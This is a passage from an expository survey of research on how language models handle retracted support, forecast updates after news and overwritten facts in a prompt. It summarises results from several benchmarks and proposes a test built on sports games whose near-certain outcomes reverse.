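| Qwen3-0.6B | 30 | 30% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30 | 67% | 47% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20 | 65% | 45% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 20 | 95% | 85% | 20% | 10% | 35% |

Qwen3-1.7B was right every time an edit added support for a conclusion, and wrong every time an edit removed support or added a defeating fact. Qwen3-0.6B answered "uncertain" to everything after the edit. It got every removal right only because "uncertain" is always the correct answer for removals. With 20 or 30 problems, a single answer moves a score by three to five points, so small differences between the models mean little. The models were also very small and had to choose a label without reasoning first.

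*AGM-Bench* (2026) is much larger. It tested seven then-frontier models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on 2,400 artificial scenarios and scored them against the AGM postulates and those of Darwiche and Pearl. All seven usually accepted the new information (Success) and avoided contradicting themselves (Consistency), but they systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation. In this benchmark, Preservation means keeping unrelated beliefs, such as the turnout figure on election night, unchanged.

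Over a series of revisions, the models held on to retracted information and dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to reason at length before answering, did better than ordinary chat models on a single revision but got worse faster as revisions accumulated. A news story that editors correct four times in an evening is more like a series of revisions than a single one.

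*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested nine somewhat newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and several of Google's Gemma 4 models. The test conversations were about invented things with names like "Kitylu", so that no model could answer from memory. In one type of conversation, the model starts with default rules, which hold unless there is an exception, and then receives new facts one by one. After each fact, it answers whether the conclusion holds and whether the fact strengthened it, weakened it or had no effect.

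Nearly all of the nine models were more accurate when a fact supported the answer they had just given than when it defeated that answer. Several correctly classified a fact as weakening the conclusion but kept the conclusion anyway. GPT-5.1, which the study lists as a standard model rather than a reasoning model, judged the conclusion correctly 64% of the time in the easier default-rule conversations and 55% in the harder ones. It scored above 90% on easier questions about properties a thing inherits from its class.

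### When support goes but the answer should stay

Suppose one of the two outlets had counted the votes itself on election night. When the agency withdrew its count, readers would have lost one reason to believe that A had won but kept another. DeltaLogic has no such case, because removing support there always makes the answer uncertain. Park, Lim and Choi note in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (November 2026) that ReviseQA also removes premises only where the answer should change. They designed their study to fill this gap.

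In its main task, a model chooses one of three candidates. A candidate with priority wins, and if none has priority, the candidate with the highest score wins. After choosing, the model reads a message that withdraws the priority, then chooses again. The original text and the model's first answer stay in the conversation.

| | The answer should stay | The answer should change |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | A 7, B 9, C 5 | A 7, B 9, C 5 |
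| Who has priority at first | B | A |
| Correct first answer | B | A |
| What the message withdraws | "B has priority" | "A has priority" |
| Correct answer afterwards | B, on score | B, on score |

The ten models were open-weight, with 4 to 32 billion parameters: three sizes each of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, plus Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B. Nearly all their first answers were correct. After the withdrawal, they averaged 93.1% where the answer should change. Where it should stay the same, they averaged only 46.7%, giving up a correct answer more than half the time.

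A test with only the cases where the answer should change would have missed this completely. Suppose that when B's priority is withdrawn, a program removes B from the contest and picks the higher scorer of the other two. The program is always right when the answer should change, because the highest scorer is then one of those two, but it is always wrong when the answer should stay the same.

| Strategy or model | Right when the answer should change | Right when it should stay |
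|---|---|---|
| Always repeat the first answer | 0% | 100% |
| Exclude the candidate who lost priority | 100% | 0% |
| Compare all three scores | 100% | 100% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 98.9% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 97.8% |
| Average of the ten models | 93.1% | 46.7% |

OLMo 3 7B behaved almost exactly like the program that excludes a candidate. Random guessing among three names would be right a third of the time, so its score of 0.2% where the answer should stay shows that it systematically avoided the correct answer. On a test made up only of cases where the answer changes, it would have looked nearly as good as Qwen3-32B. Most models scored far above or far below the average of 46.7%. Size does not fully explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 8B scored 91.1% where the answer should stay and the larger Qwen3-14B scored only 17.1%.

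When the models could write a brief reason before answering, their average accuracy rose to 74.5% where the answer should stay and hardly moved where it should change. In the cases where the answer should stay, Qwen3-14B went from 17.1% to 97.5%, but Mistral 7B only went from 5.4% to 9.0%. With reasoning, Gemma 3 4B had the opposite problem, scoring 97.5% where the answer should stay but only 43.2% where it should change.

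The models' written reasons show one way this goes wrong. In one problem, candidate S loses priority but still has the highest score, 837. Two Gemma 3 models stated the rule correctly but left S out of the comparison and picked X, with 774, as the highest scorer. Two Qwen3 models included S and chose correctly. Llama 3.1 8B recited the rule without comparing any scores.

### The same test on stories and proofs

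Park and colleagues adapted three existing datasets in the same way. One of them, bAbI, consists of very short stories. If Mary is reported to be in the kitchen and later in the garden, a model should change its answer to the kitchen when the later report is withdrawn, but should still answer the garden when the earlier one is withdrawn instead.

The FOLIO problems use first-order logic, and each withdrawal removes one premise. In the ProofWriter problems, a statement often has several independent proofs. For example, if Anne is blue and kind, and both blue people and kind people are quiet, there are two ways to prove that Anne is quiet. If the message withdraws "Anne is blue", it still follows that she is quiet because she is kind. In both datasets, the correct answer after a withdrawal is either the original answer ("true" or "false") or "unknown".

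These are the averages for the ten models, in per cent:

| Task | First answer | Should stay, direct | Should stay, with brief reasoning | Should change, direct | Should change, with brief reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority and scores | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

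The models often answered FOLIO and ProofWriter problems wrongly at first, so over-retraction explains only part of their low scores. It is fairer to measure the change from their first answers. When the models answered directly, accuracy on problems where the answer should stay the same fell by 32 points on FOLIO and 24 on ProofWriter. The FOLIO result also rests on only 24 original problems, which the researchers turned into 500 by changing names, reordering premises and negating conclusions.

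bAbI comes closest to a series of news reports, and without reasoning it produced the reverse pattern. The models did worse when they had to go back to the earlier location than when they had to keep the current one. With brief reasoning, they did about equally well on both.

On ProofWriter, Qwen3-32B also confused a withdrawn conclusion with a false one. In one problem, it wrote that the statement could not be derived from the remaining premises, but then answered "false" instead of the correct "unknown".

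A model can drop conclusions too readily in one task and fail to change them when it should in another. Answering directly in the priority task, Qwen3-4B was right in every case where the answer should change, but in only 29.2% of those where it should stay the same. On ProofWriter, it was right in 49.0% of the cases where the answer should stay the same and 15.4% of those where it should change. Dhanda similarly found that the same model got none of the ProofWriter problems right once the support for a conclusion was removed.

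### Instructions and blocked attention

If the models simply misunderstood the task, a clearer prompt should help. Park and colleagues tried thirteen extra instructions on five of the models. When the models answered directly, telling them to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 points on questions where the answer should stay the same. General advice to be careful and accurate raised it by 1.4 points.

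The effect also varied by task, from a gain of 8.6 points on the priority problems to a loss of 0.8 on FOLIO. One instruction nearly stated the solution: "Do not change an answer merely because a withdrawal occurred." This instruction and a similar one produced an average gain of 1.8 points. Even these small differences are uncertain, because the models generated separate first answers for the runs without an extra instruction.

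The researchers also tested whether the error occurs because a model relies too heavily on its own first answer or because it fails to go back to the evidence. In nine of the models, they blocked attention from the last token of the prompt to the original evidence, to the first answer, or to both, and measured how accuracy changed.

On the priority task, where the answer should stay the same, blocking the first answer changed average accuracy by less than one point, while blocking the evidence lowered it by 12.3 points. On bAbI, blocking both lowered accuracy by almost 40 points. On FOLIO, no blocking changed accuracy much. These averages combine opposite effects in different models. For example, blocking the first answer on the priority task raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 22 points and lowered Gemma 3 4B's by 18.

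This experiment cannot settle whether a model re-examines the evidence. The tokens between the evidence and the end of the prompt already carried information from the evidence, which could still reach the last token through them. The block applied only to the prompt, not to the words the model then generated. The comparison run also used different software and its own set of first answers, so some of the differences may be unrelated to blocking.

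### What training changed

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a task, had a much larger effect than instructions. Park and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They trained five of the models separately on each task, using 500 examples of correct answers after a withdrawal, or 1,000 for the priority task.

Average accuracy on new problems of the same kind where the answer should stay the same rose by 31.5 to 53.2 percentage points, depending on the task. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the priority problems rose from 17.1% to 99.8%. Average accuracy also rose on problems where the answer should change, so the models had not just learned to repeat their earlier answers.

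But most of the improvement didn't carry over to other tasks. Where the answer should stay the same, models trained on the priority problems gained only 6.0 points on FOLIO, 2.0 on ProofWriter and 5.8 on bAbI. Where it should change, they lost 3.6 points on FOLIO. Llama 3.1 8B even got worse at keeping justified answers on FOLIO, falling from 16.4% to 5.6%. A general procedure for checking what evidence remains should have carried over better, so the models may instead have learned regularities of each task, such as which scores to compare.

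Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026), in *ArgGYM*, had some more success with generalization. Their benchmark contains twelve tasks about networks of arguments that support and defeat one another, and a program computes which claims stand. In one task, a model must identify which claims change status and give the new status of each, which is what matters after a correction.

Training a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with automatic rewards for correct answers raised the share of new problems it solved completely from 20.4% to 53.3%. These problems included types and levels absent from its training. However, the largest gains came on tasks that required constructing arguments or preferences, and training helped on only some of thirteen outside benchmarks.

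The benchmark also has results for recent models without this extra training. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 45.0% of the problems completely, with 57.5% at the five simplest levels and 35.0% at the five most complex. Qwen3.8 27B solved 39.2%. Reasoning about defeated arguments is therefore still hard for such models. The scores cover all twelve tasks, so they don't measure how often the models drop the wrong conclusion after a correction.

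### From puzzles to news reports

The puzzles are useful because they rule out most other explanations for a wrong answer. In the priority task, the model gets three scores and a message quoting the exact sentence to disregard, and it needs no outside knowledge. A model that fails here has trouble with the reasoning, not with finding the correction. With news, the model must also find the correction, and an editor may rewrite a paragraph without marking the change.

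News can also make the task easier. The 23:40 report on election night says that B won, so a model can copy the answer to the main question without working out what follows from the remaining evidence. The puzzles are more relevant to the hour before that report, when the agency has withdrawn its count and no article gives the new answer, and to side questions such as the turnout figure.

Puzzles also differ from news in that their premises are true until the tester withdraws them, whereas readers trust news sources to different degrees. If a newspaper withdraws one claim from an informant, its readers have reason to doubt the informant's other claims, so dropping more than strict logic requires can be sensible. A model that learned this habit from real articles would do badly on the priority task, where losing priority is not evidence about a candidate's score. Logic puzzles also usually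 accept "unknown" as a full answer, but in news the reports that still stand often make one outcome more likely than another.

Park and colleagues found that training on one puzzle hardly improves performance on another, so a model's score on puzzles may also be a poor guide to how it handles a corrected news story. The benchmarks also don't cover the strongest models of late 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable models.

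## How far forecasts move when the news changes

A forecast, unlike a conclusion in a logic puzzle, can move in the right direction but by too little or too much. On election night, the agency's call should raise the chance that A won from 97% to 99.8%, and withdrawing the call should bring it back to 97%. Papers on forecasting call every such change in a forecast an update, whether or not the world has changed.

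### Getting a probability out of a model

The simplest method is to ask the model to state a number. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026) had models rate the chance of an event from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 10 ("almost certain"). A model would probably answer 10 both before and after the agency's call, because the call should raise A's chance by much less than one step on this scale.

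Another method uses the probabilities that a model computes for each possible next token. If a prompt offers A and B as answers, the probability of the token "A" can stand for the model's confidence in that option. Models sometimes favour an option because of its place in the list, so *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) rotates the options and combines the results. The raw probabilities can also be far too extreme. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) adjusts those of Gemma 3 12B to match how often the model was right, which lowers a raw 97% to 74%.

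A tester can also ask the same question a hundred times and count how often the model gives each answer. For a one-word answer, that frequency should approach the token probability. If the model reasons first, the two can differ, because the model may reach different answers in different runs, and by the end of any single run it may be almost certain to write the answer it has just argued for.

The methods give different results partly because they measure different things. When a prompt asks who will win, a model might put 99% of its token probability on "A" because A is the better single answer, yet state a 70% chance when asked for a probability. Yuan and colleagues also averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, which measures how sure a model is of its wording. A switch from a confident "yes" to a confident "no" would barely change that average, so a tester has to convert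 the average before using it as a forecast.

Probabilities that a model gives in separate conversations may be inconsistent. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, checked for this with imaginary bets. If a model gives A a 60% chance of winning and B a 50% chance when exactly one of them will win, someone could sell it a bet on each for a total of 1.10 and pay out only 1, whoever won.

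### What a correct change would be

In tests with coins and cards, the tester knows the rules that generate the evidence and can calculate the right probability with Bayes' rule. News events have no such known rules, so one substitute is to calculate what the model's own beliefs imply once the evidence arrives, as *BASIL* (2025) does.

Yuan and colleagues compare models with human forecasters instead. In their example, a forecaster gives GPT-6 a 55% chance of coming out in 2025, and a credible rumour might justify raising that to 70%. Scoring the forecast against the final outcome would reward a model that had guessed 100% without good reason. But human crowds can also react too slowly or too strongly.

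Final outcomes are still useful for judging accuracy over many forecasts. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A 97% forecast scores 0.0009 if the event happens and 0.94 if it does not.

Researchers can also find errors without an outcome or a human reference. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses the rule that a rational forecaster should not expect their own forecast to rise or fall on average. Someone at 97% may well expect confirmation, but if there is a 94% chance of news that raises the forecast to 100%, the other 6% must be news that lowers it to about 50%, so that the average stays at 97%. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) instead tests whether upward changes in a forecast tend to overshoot the value that follows. On series of numbers, a language model overreacted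 much as people do, most strongly when shocks faded quickly.

### EvolveCast: before and after a headline

Yuan and colleagues built their benchmark, EvolveCast, from Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts of events. They kept 203 yes-or-no questions with at least 100 forecasts each. They treated a new comment on a question as a sign that news had arrived, then searched the preceding week for the article most similar to the comment. This gave 1,613 question-article pairs. In a manual check of 20 pairs, 90% of the articles were relevant.

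Six small models each forecast twice, first from the question alone and then with the dated headline. Three were versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, trained in reasoning, and the other three were their base counterparts without that training.

When the models gave their ratings in words, their forecasts moved the same way as the crowd's (up, down or not at all) in only 22% to 35% of cases. Random guessing among the three options would match 33% of the time. The models' changes typically differed from the crowd's by about 15 or 16 points on a 100-point scale, and their forecasts were further from the crowd's after the news than before it.

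These scores partly reflect how agreement was measured. The ratings could move only in whole steps, while even the smallest movement by the crowd counted as up or down. But agreement was just as low when the researchers used token probabilities and ignored changes below five points, so the measurement can't be the whole explanation. The models did much better when the prompt asked directly whether the headline should move the forecast up, down or not at all. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model went from 34% agreement to almost 49%, which means it could often tell what the news meant without adjusting its own forecast suitably.

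Yuan and colleagues conclude that models tend to change their forecasts too little. Answers to the direct question support this for the two larger DeepSeek models, which strongly favoured "still". But the smallest one often answered "up" when the crowd's forecast had fallen or stayed the same. They suggest that what a model learned in pretraining outweighs a short headline, but they did not test this.

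The two larger models did worse when given the whole sequence of headlines instead of only the latest. The 7-billion-parameter model's agreement with the crowd fell from 35% to 32%, and both models more often changed their forecasts when the crowd had not changed its own. This matters because a chatbot that searches the news may retrieve superseded reports along with the latest one. Adding the crowd's current forecast to the prompt did not help.

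EvolveCast provides little evidence about forecasts near certainty. It converts each human probability P to 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the base-2 logarithm of 2P. As printed, this formula turns 70% into 62% and 100% into 73%, so the human reference can never exceed 73%, while a model's rating can reach the top of the scale.

### BayesBench: many turns of evidence

Samanta and colleagues tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the simplest task, a model sees 100 flips of a coin one at a time and predicts the next flip after each. If every possible bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability that the next flip is heads is (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). After 15 heads in 20 flips, that is 16/22, or 73%.

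The models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction, but the smaller ones often stayed too close to 50% and the larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. Some of the overshoot may come from the prompt, which asked for a prediction of the next flip. "Heads" is the best prediction whether its probability is 73% or 99%, so a model that has learned to give the best answer would put nearly all its token probability on "heads" in both cases.

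In another task, a model reads a person's film ratings, infers which of four types of viewer the person is, and predicts their rating of one more film. The table gives the distance between the model's probabilities and the exact ones, where 0 means a perfect match and 100 means no overlap.

| Model | Distance for the viewer's type | Distance for the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
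| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The largest models were better at identifying the viewer, but their probabilities for the rating were further from the correct ones. Some error was unavoidable because the exact calculation used each type's full spread of ratings, while the models were given only averages. A similar problem arises on election night if a model correctly lowers its probability that A won but not its probability that A will name a cabinet.

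Samanta and colleagues had models judge who was at fault in personal disputes posted on Reddit. The models leaned more towards the poster's side when a simulated poster told the story in conversation than when they read the same facts as plain text. The largest models mostly corrected this as evidence against the poster accumulated.

### Poker: large changes with little connection to the evidence

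*Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* (Ilanyan and Jain, 2026) compares 1,084 of Llama 3.1 70B's beliefs about its opponent's hand in two-player poker with two calculations. One uses only the cards, and the other also uses the opponent's actions, such as a raise, which may make a strong hand more likely.

The model's changes in belief were three to six times too large and almost unrelated to the correct changes, with a correlation of about 0.06. Most poker hands are weak, but the model gave weak hands a probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%.

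The model changed its belief by a similar amount whatever the evidence. Ilanyan and Jain describe this as belief inertia, although the model did not simply keep its old belief. Someone who updated this way on election night would react too strongly to a rumour and far too little to the official count.

### The pull of an earlier answer

EvolveCast left the model's first forecast out of the second prompt. In a long conversation that forecast would usually be present, and two studies tested the effect of including it.

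Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, used records of 2,000 intensive-care patients. Models estimated the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. In one experiment, the researchers kept the patient's current data the same and changed only the earlier estimate in the prompt. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 points on average. In another, they kept the earlier estimate and changed the breathing measurements:

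| Strength of the new evidence | Change after worse measurements | Change after better measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | +16 points | −12 points |
| Moderate | +31 points | −19 points |
| Strong | +45 points | −26 points |

The main model, Qwen3-8B, responded to the strength of the evidence, unlike Llama in poker, but responded more to bad news than to good. Its estimate stayed the same 97% of the time when it received redundant information, as a reader's should when a second outlet copies the agency. However, the model ranked patients by risk only slightly better than chance, so its accuracy offers little guidance on how far its estimates should have moved.

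Kumaran and colleagues asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city, then gave them advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy. The prompt either showed or hid the model's first answer. When the answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered Gemma 3 12B's confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, while supporting advice changed it by about the right amount. After opposing advice, Gemma switched answers in 85% of cases when its first answer was hidden and 39% when it was visible.

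How sure the model was at first also mattered. Advice with 50% accuracy on a two-way choice is worthless, and advice with 70% accuracy should reverse only answers that the model holds with less than 70% confidence. These are the levels below which Gemma switched more often than not when its first answer was hidden:

| Accuracy of the opposing advice | Ideal level | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
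| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Switching dropped sharply above these levels. Under Bayes' rule, a model that starts out 97% confident and receives opposing advice that is 70% accurate should end at 93%, with no sudden drop along the way.

### Whether the findings conflict

| Study | Models | How it read beliefs | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Six, 1.5B–8B | Ratings and token probabilities | Human forecasters | Often too little, or the wrong direction |
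| Samanta and colleagues, coin task | Seven, 3B–70B | Token probabilities | Exact | Small models too little, large ones too much |
| Ilanyan and Jain | Llama 3.1 70B | Elicited beliefs | Exact | Too much, whatever the evidence |
| Kumaran and colleagues, first answer hidden | Mainly Gemma 3 12B | Adjusted token probabilities | Exact | Too much after opposing advice |
| Kumaran and colleagues, first answer visible | Mainly Gemma 3 12B | Adjusted token probabilities | Exact | Fewer switches and too much confidence in the first answer |

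The same model can under-react in some conditions and over-react in others, so the results do not contradict each other. In the latitude experiment, the same model on the same questions was either underconfident or overconfident in its first answer after opposing advice, depending on whether the prompt showed that answer. Llama 3.1 70B also both under-reacted and over-reacted. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) read beliefs from the model's internal states during repeated games and found that Llama's belief changes were about the right size in early rounds but too small later.

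The studies also differ in the strength of the evidence. A single poker action or a piece of doubtful advice justifies only a small change, which a model can easily exceed. An official result justifies a change of almost 100 points, which no model can exceed by much.

All the models in the table are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Filbry and colleagues tested newer ones in an invented world of proteins, where a model chooses experiments to work out which class a protein belongs to. Without reasoning, models generally broke Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could run code, they also closely approximated probabilities that have no exact formula. Current models can therefore do the arithmetic of belief revision when the problem gives them the starting probabilities and the reliability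 of each experiment. News reports give neither, so a model must still judge how much weight to give an agency's call.

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten frontier models of early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 150 forecasting questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on real events. The models forecast at five points in each market's life and could search the web for earlier articles. Four of the ten beat the market price just after opening. All ten did much worse than the market just before it closed, and when the price was above 90% or below 10%.

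That doesn't necessarily mean the models ignored late news. Traders may have had information that a web search did not return, and *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) also found that markets incorporated breaking news faster than models. The score also magnifies small differences near certainty because it divides the model's Brier score by the market's. If the market's forecast is 97%, the model's is 90% and the event happens, the model's Brier score is about 11 times the market's, although both forecasts were good.

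### When a near-certain outcome reverses

No published controlled test appears to measure what a language model believes after an outcome it rated at least 95% likely is reversed. Kumaran and colleagues come closest, but they gave models advice of limited reliability rather than a decisive result. Lee and colleagues do not report separate results for markets that reversed. Sports could provide suitable cases, but *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) used only forecasts collected before kickoff. *Inferring Events from Time Series using Language Models* (2025) tested the reverse task, in which models had to guess what had happened during a game from changes in the win probabilities.

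The company Recall had models predict the winner during an American football game between Dallas and Kansas City. DeepSeek and Grok never predicted a Dallas win, even when Dallas was 11 points ahead, and GPT-5.1 cited betting odds in 99.6% of its predictions. One game is too little evidence to generalize from, and following the odds may have been sensible.

Suitable reversals are fairly common. On November 5, 2019, ESPN's published forecast gave the Chicago Bulls a 96.9% chance against the Los Angeles Lakers, and the Bulls lost 112–118. In *The Blown Lead Paradox*, Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026) calculated how often a team that reaches 95% should go on to lose. Suppose two teams start at 50% each and the probabilities are accurate and move smoothly. Each team's average forecast must stay at 50%, so each reaches 95% in 50/95 of games and loses 5% of those. For both teams together, that is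 2 × 50/95 × 5%, or 1 game in 19. The same holds for unequal teams, as long as neither starts above 95%.

In real basketball games from 2018 to 2024, teams that reached 95% on ESPN's feed lost 6.5% of the time, although the feed implied 4.2%. That is about 80 reversals a season, enough for a test of language models along these lines:

- The tester writes short, timed reports of games played after the model's training ended, or changes the names and scores, so that the model cannot remember the result.
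- The model gives a probability at the leader's peak, in words and through token probabilities. Only games in which the model itself gives the leader at least 95% count.
- A further report gives the official final score. For every game that reversed, the test includes one in which the leader held on, so that a model gains nothing by distrusting all leaders.
- In a second version, the earlier reports describe a close game and the model starts near 60%, but the final report is the same.
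- The tester runs each version with the model's first answer visible and with it hidden.
- Follow-up questions cover a conclusion that depended on the leader winning, such as its place in the next round, and an unrelated fact, such as attendance.

Once the model reads the official score, its forecast should be almost the same whether it started at 60% or 97%. If it is slower to accept the result when it started at 97%, the difference measures belief inertia from near-certainty, separately from any general difficulty with reading the final report. The same games could test support withdrawal if the final score were replaced with a notice withdrawing the report of the lead. The model should then return to the probability it gave before it read about the lead.

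The same design would work for invented elections, but the tester would have to state how reliable the forecaster, the agency and the official count are, because no published feed gives a reference probability for an invented race.

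## Experiments on overwritten facts in a prompt, and what happens inside the model

Sometimes a new report simply replaces an old figure. During the count on election night, successive bulletins might put A's lead at 4,000 votes, then 900, then 250, and a reader who wants the current lead only has to find the latest figure. Researchers test models on an artificial version of this task, in which a prompt gives a variable one value after another and the model has to state the latest.

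A model that answers "900" after the third bulletin has made an old-value error, meaning it returned an earlier value of the right variable. Psychologists call it proactive interference when earlier values make the latest one harder to recall, and retroactive interference when later values make an earlier one harder to recall.

### Accuracy as the updates pile up

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a shuffled stream of updates to as many as 46 variables, with names such as "visual art" and "landform". Each variable took between 3 and 400 successive values, and the model then had to list the latest value of each. Accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of updates doubled. Models from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters all showed this decline, though the larger ones declined more slowly. The experiments ended in May 2025, so the models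 tested are old.

To test whether longer prompts caused the decline, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same length and changed only how many variables the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two variables, but its accuracy fell below 5% with 46. Prompt length cannot explain that drop, but answer length might contribute, since the model had to write out 46 values instead of two.

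Telling a model to disregard all earlier updates to a variable barely helped, raising accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 updates. The errors then clustered on the values just before the instruction. The researchers got better results by inserting a fake question about the current values, a fake answer, and a new user message introducing the remaining updates. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 updates as it otherwise did with 30 to 45. But this method makes the model discount everything before the inserted exchange, so on election night it could also ignore the turnout figure.

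In three of four comparisons, models that reasoned before answering did no better than their non-reasoning counterparts. Some models could correctly state that the answer was at the end of the stream but were no better at finding it. In the psychological studies that Wang and Sun cite, by contrast, people's recall levels off, so more old values do little further harm beyond a certain point.

### First values and latest values

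In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) asked 39 models for the first value of each variable in the same kind of stream, and separately for the latest value. With three values per variable, the models averaged 94% on both questions. With 300, they averaged 25% on first values and 3% on latest values.

The researchers combined each model's results at all loads into one score per question, with a maximum of about 188. All 39 models scored higher on first values, by 69.5 points on average. This average gap was 1.73 times the standard deviation of the gaps (d = 1.73). By contrast, people in comparable experiments usually forget old associations more than new ones, although long practice with the old ones can reverse this.

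The gap between first-value and latest-value scores varied greatly between models. OpenAI's o1 scored 186 on first values and 22 on latest values, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178 and 170. Model size explained 49% of the variation in first-value scores but only 6% for latest values. Wang and Sun had found a clearer benefit from size. Chattaraj and Raj suggest the results differ because their own tests included more mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

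The layout of the stream may account for part of the gap. The stream seems to open with the first values of all 46 variables, followed by the shuffled updates. If so, a model can find every first value in one block, while the latest values are scattered. A version with the latest values together at the end would show how much this matters, but the study doesn't include one.

Models do much better with a single variable. Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati (2026), in *Compress and Forget*, repeatedly changed one attribute of one person, such as a favourite animal. Qwen2.5-7B was right at least 96% of the time with up to 32 values and 81% of the time with 64. Storing its weights in 4 bits instead of 16, a common way to save memory, lowered its accuracy with 64 values to 68%. Across the three small models in the study, 2,007 of the 2,009 errors with 16-bit weights were earlier values of the same attribute.

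### CICM: sorting the wrong answers

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of these errors, which it calls stale binding. Its benchmark, Controlled In-Context Memory (CICM), classifies each wrong answer as an old value of the right variable, a value of another variable, or something else.

In the simplest task, a prompt reassigns one variable several times among unrelated lines. Of Qwen2.5-7B's 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the variable and two were other values from the prompt. With eight old values, the model was right 51% of the time in 20-line prompts and 38% in 80-line prompts. It was almost always right in prompts of the same length without overwrites. The same model did far better with 32 values in Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati's experiments, so the form of the prompt matters a great deal.

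Larger models could handle more updates. Guo and colleagues also ran a harder version with 256 old identifiers, such as room or delivery-route codes, and a late message that mentioned one of them and marked it as obsolete. These are the results for 36 prompts per model, all with some reasoning allowed:

| Model | Current value | Old value |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 32 |
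| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 | 0 |

Newer reasoning models have therefore largely solved the task for a single variable, even when it is overwritten hundreds of times. o1 did poorly in Chattaraj and Raj's test because it had to track 46 variables at once.

The answer format can change which errors a model makes without changing its accuracy much. On preference questions from another benchmark, ICF-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B was right about 70% of the time whether it wrote its own answer or chose from a list. When it wrote its own, 82% of its errors were old preferences, compared with 29% when it chose from a list. A multiple-choice test of corrected news could therefore estimate accuracy fairly but underestimate how often a model repeats the superseded report.

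### Repeating an old value

News articles often repeat a superseded report as background, such as that two outlets had earlier called the race for A. CICM tests the effect of similar mentions in 1,200 dialogues about preferences in music, meals and learning styles. In half of them, the user mentions an old choice again shortly before the question.

In the original version, the user says they are "still thinking about" the old choice, and Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value 85% of the time. This wording is ambiguous, since a person who is still thinking about a vegan diet may be returning to it. When the researchers changed the sentence to say that the choice was no longer current, the rate fell to 25.5%.

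Another experiment changed only the position of this clearly labelled mention. Moving it from 20–32 messages before the question to 2–8 messages before raised Qwen's rate of old answers from 15% to 37%. Even accurate, clearly worded background paragraphs can therefore mislead a small model. GPT-4o, a stronger model from 2024, gave no old answers in either position.

Clarifying in the question that later mentions of earlier choices were not updates raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original dialogues from 80% to 89%, but lowered Qwen's from 12% to 7%. Guo and colleagues suggest that the phrase "earlier choices" may have made the old values more prominent for Qwen, but they did not test this.

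### Whether the earliest or the most recent old values come back

The studies disagree about which old values models return.

| Study | Prompt | Old values that came back |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | One variable among unrelated lines | Mostly the most recent |
| Wang and Sun | 46 variables, shuffled updates | The most recent when there were few updates, and many of the earliest when there were many |
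| Chattaraj and Raj | 46 variables, apparently with all first values in an opening block | Early ones when there were few updates, and near the middle on average when there were many |

The conflict is sharpest when a variable takes only three values, which leaves only two wrong ones. In that case, all 54 of Qwen2.5-7B's old-value errors in CICM were the more recent of the two. By contrast, Chattaraj and Raj found that wrong values came from close to the start, on average 0.12 of the way through the whole series.

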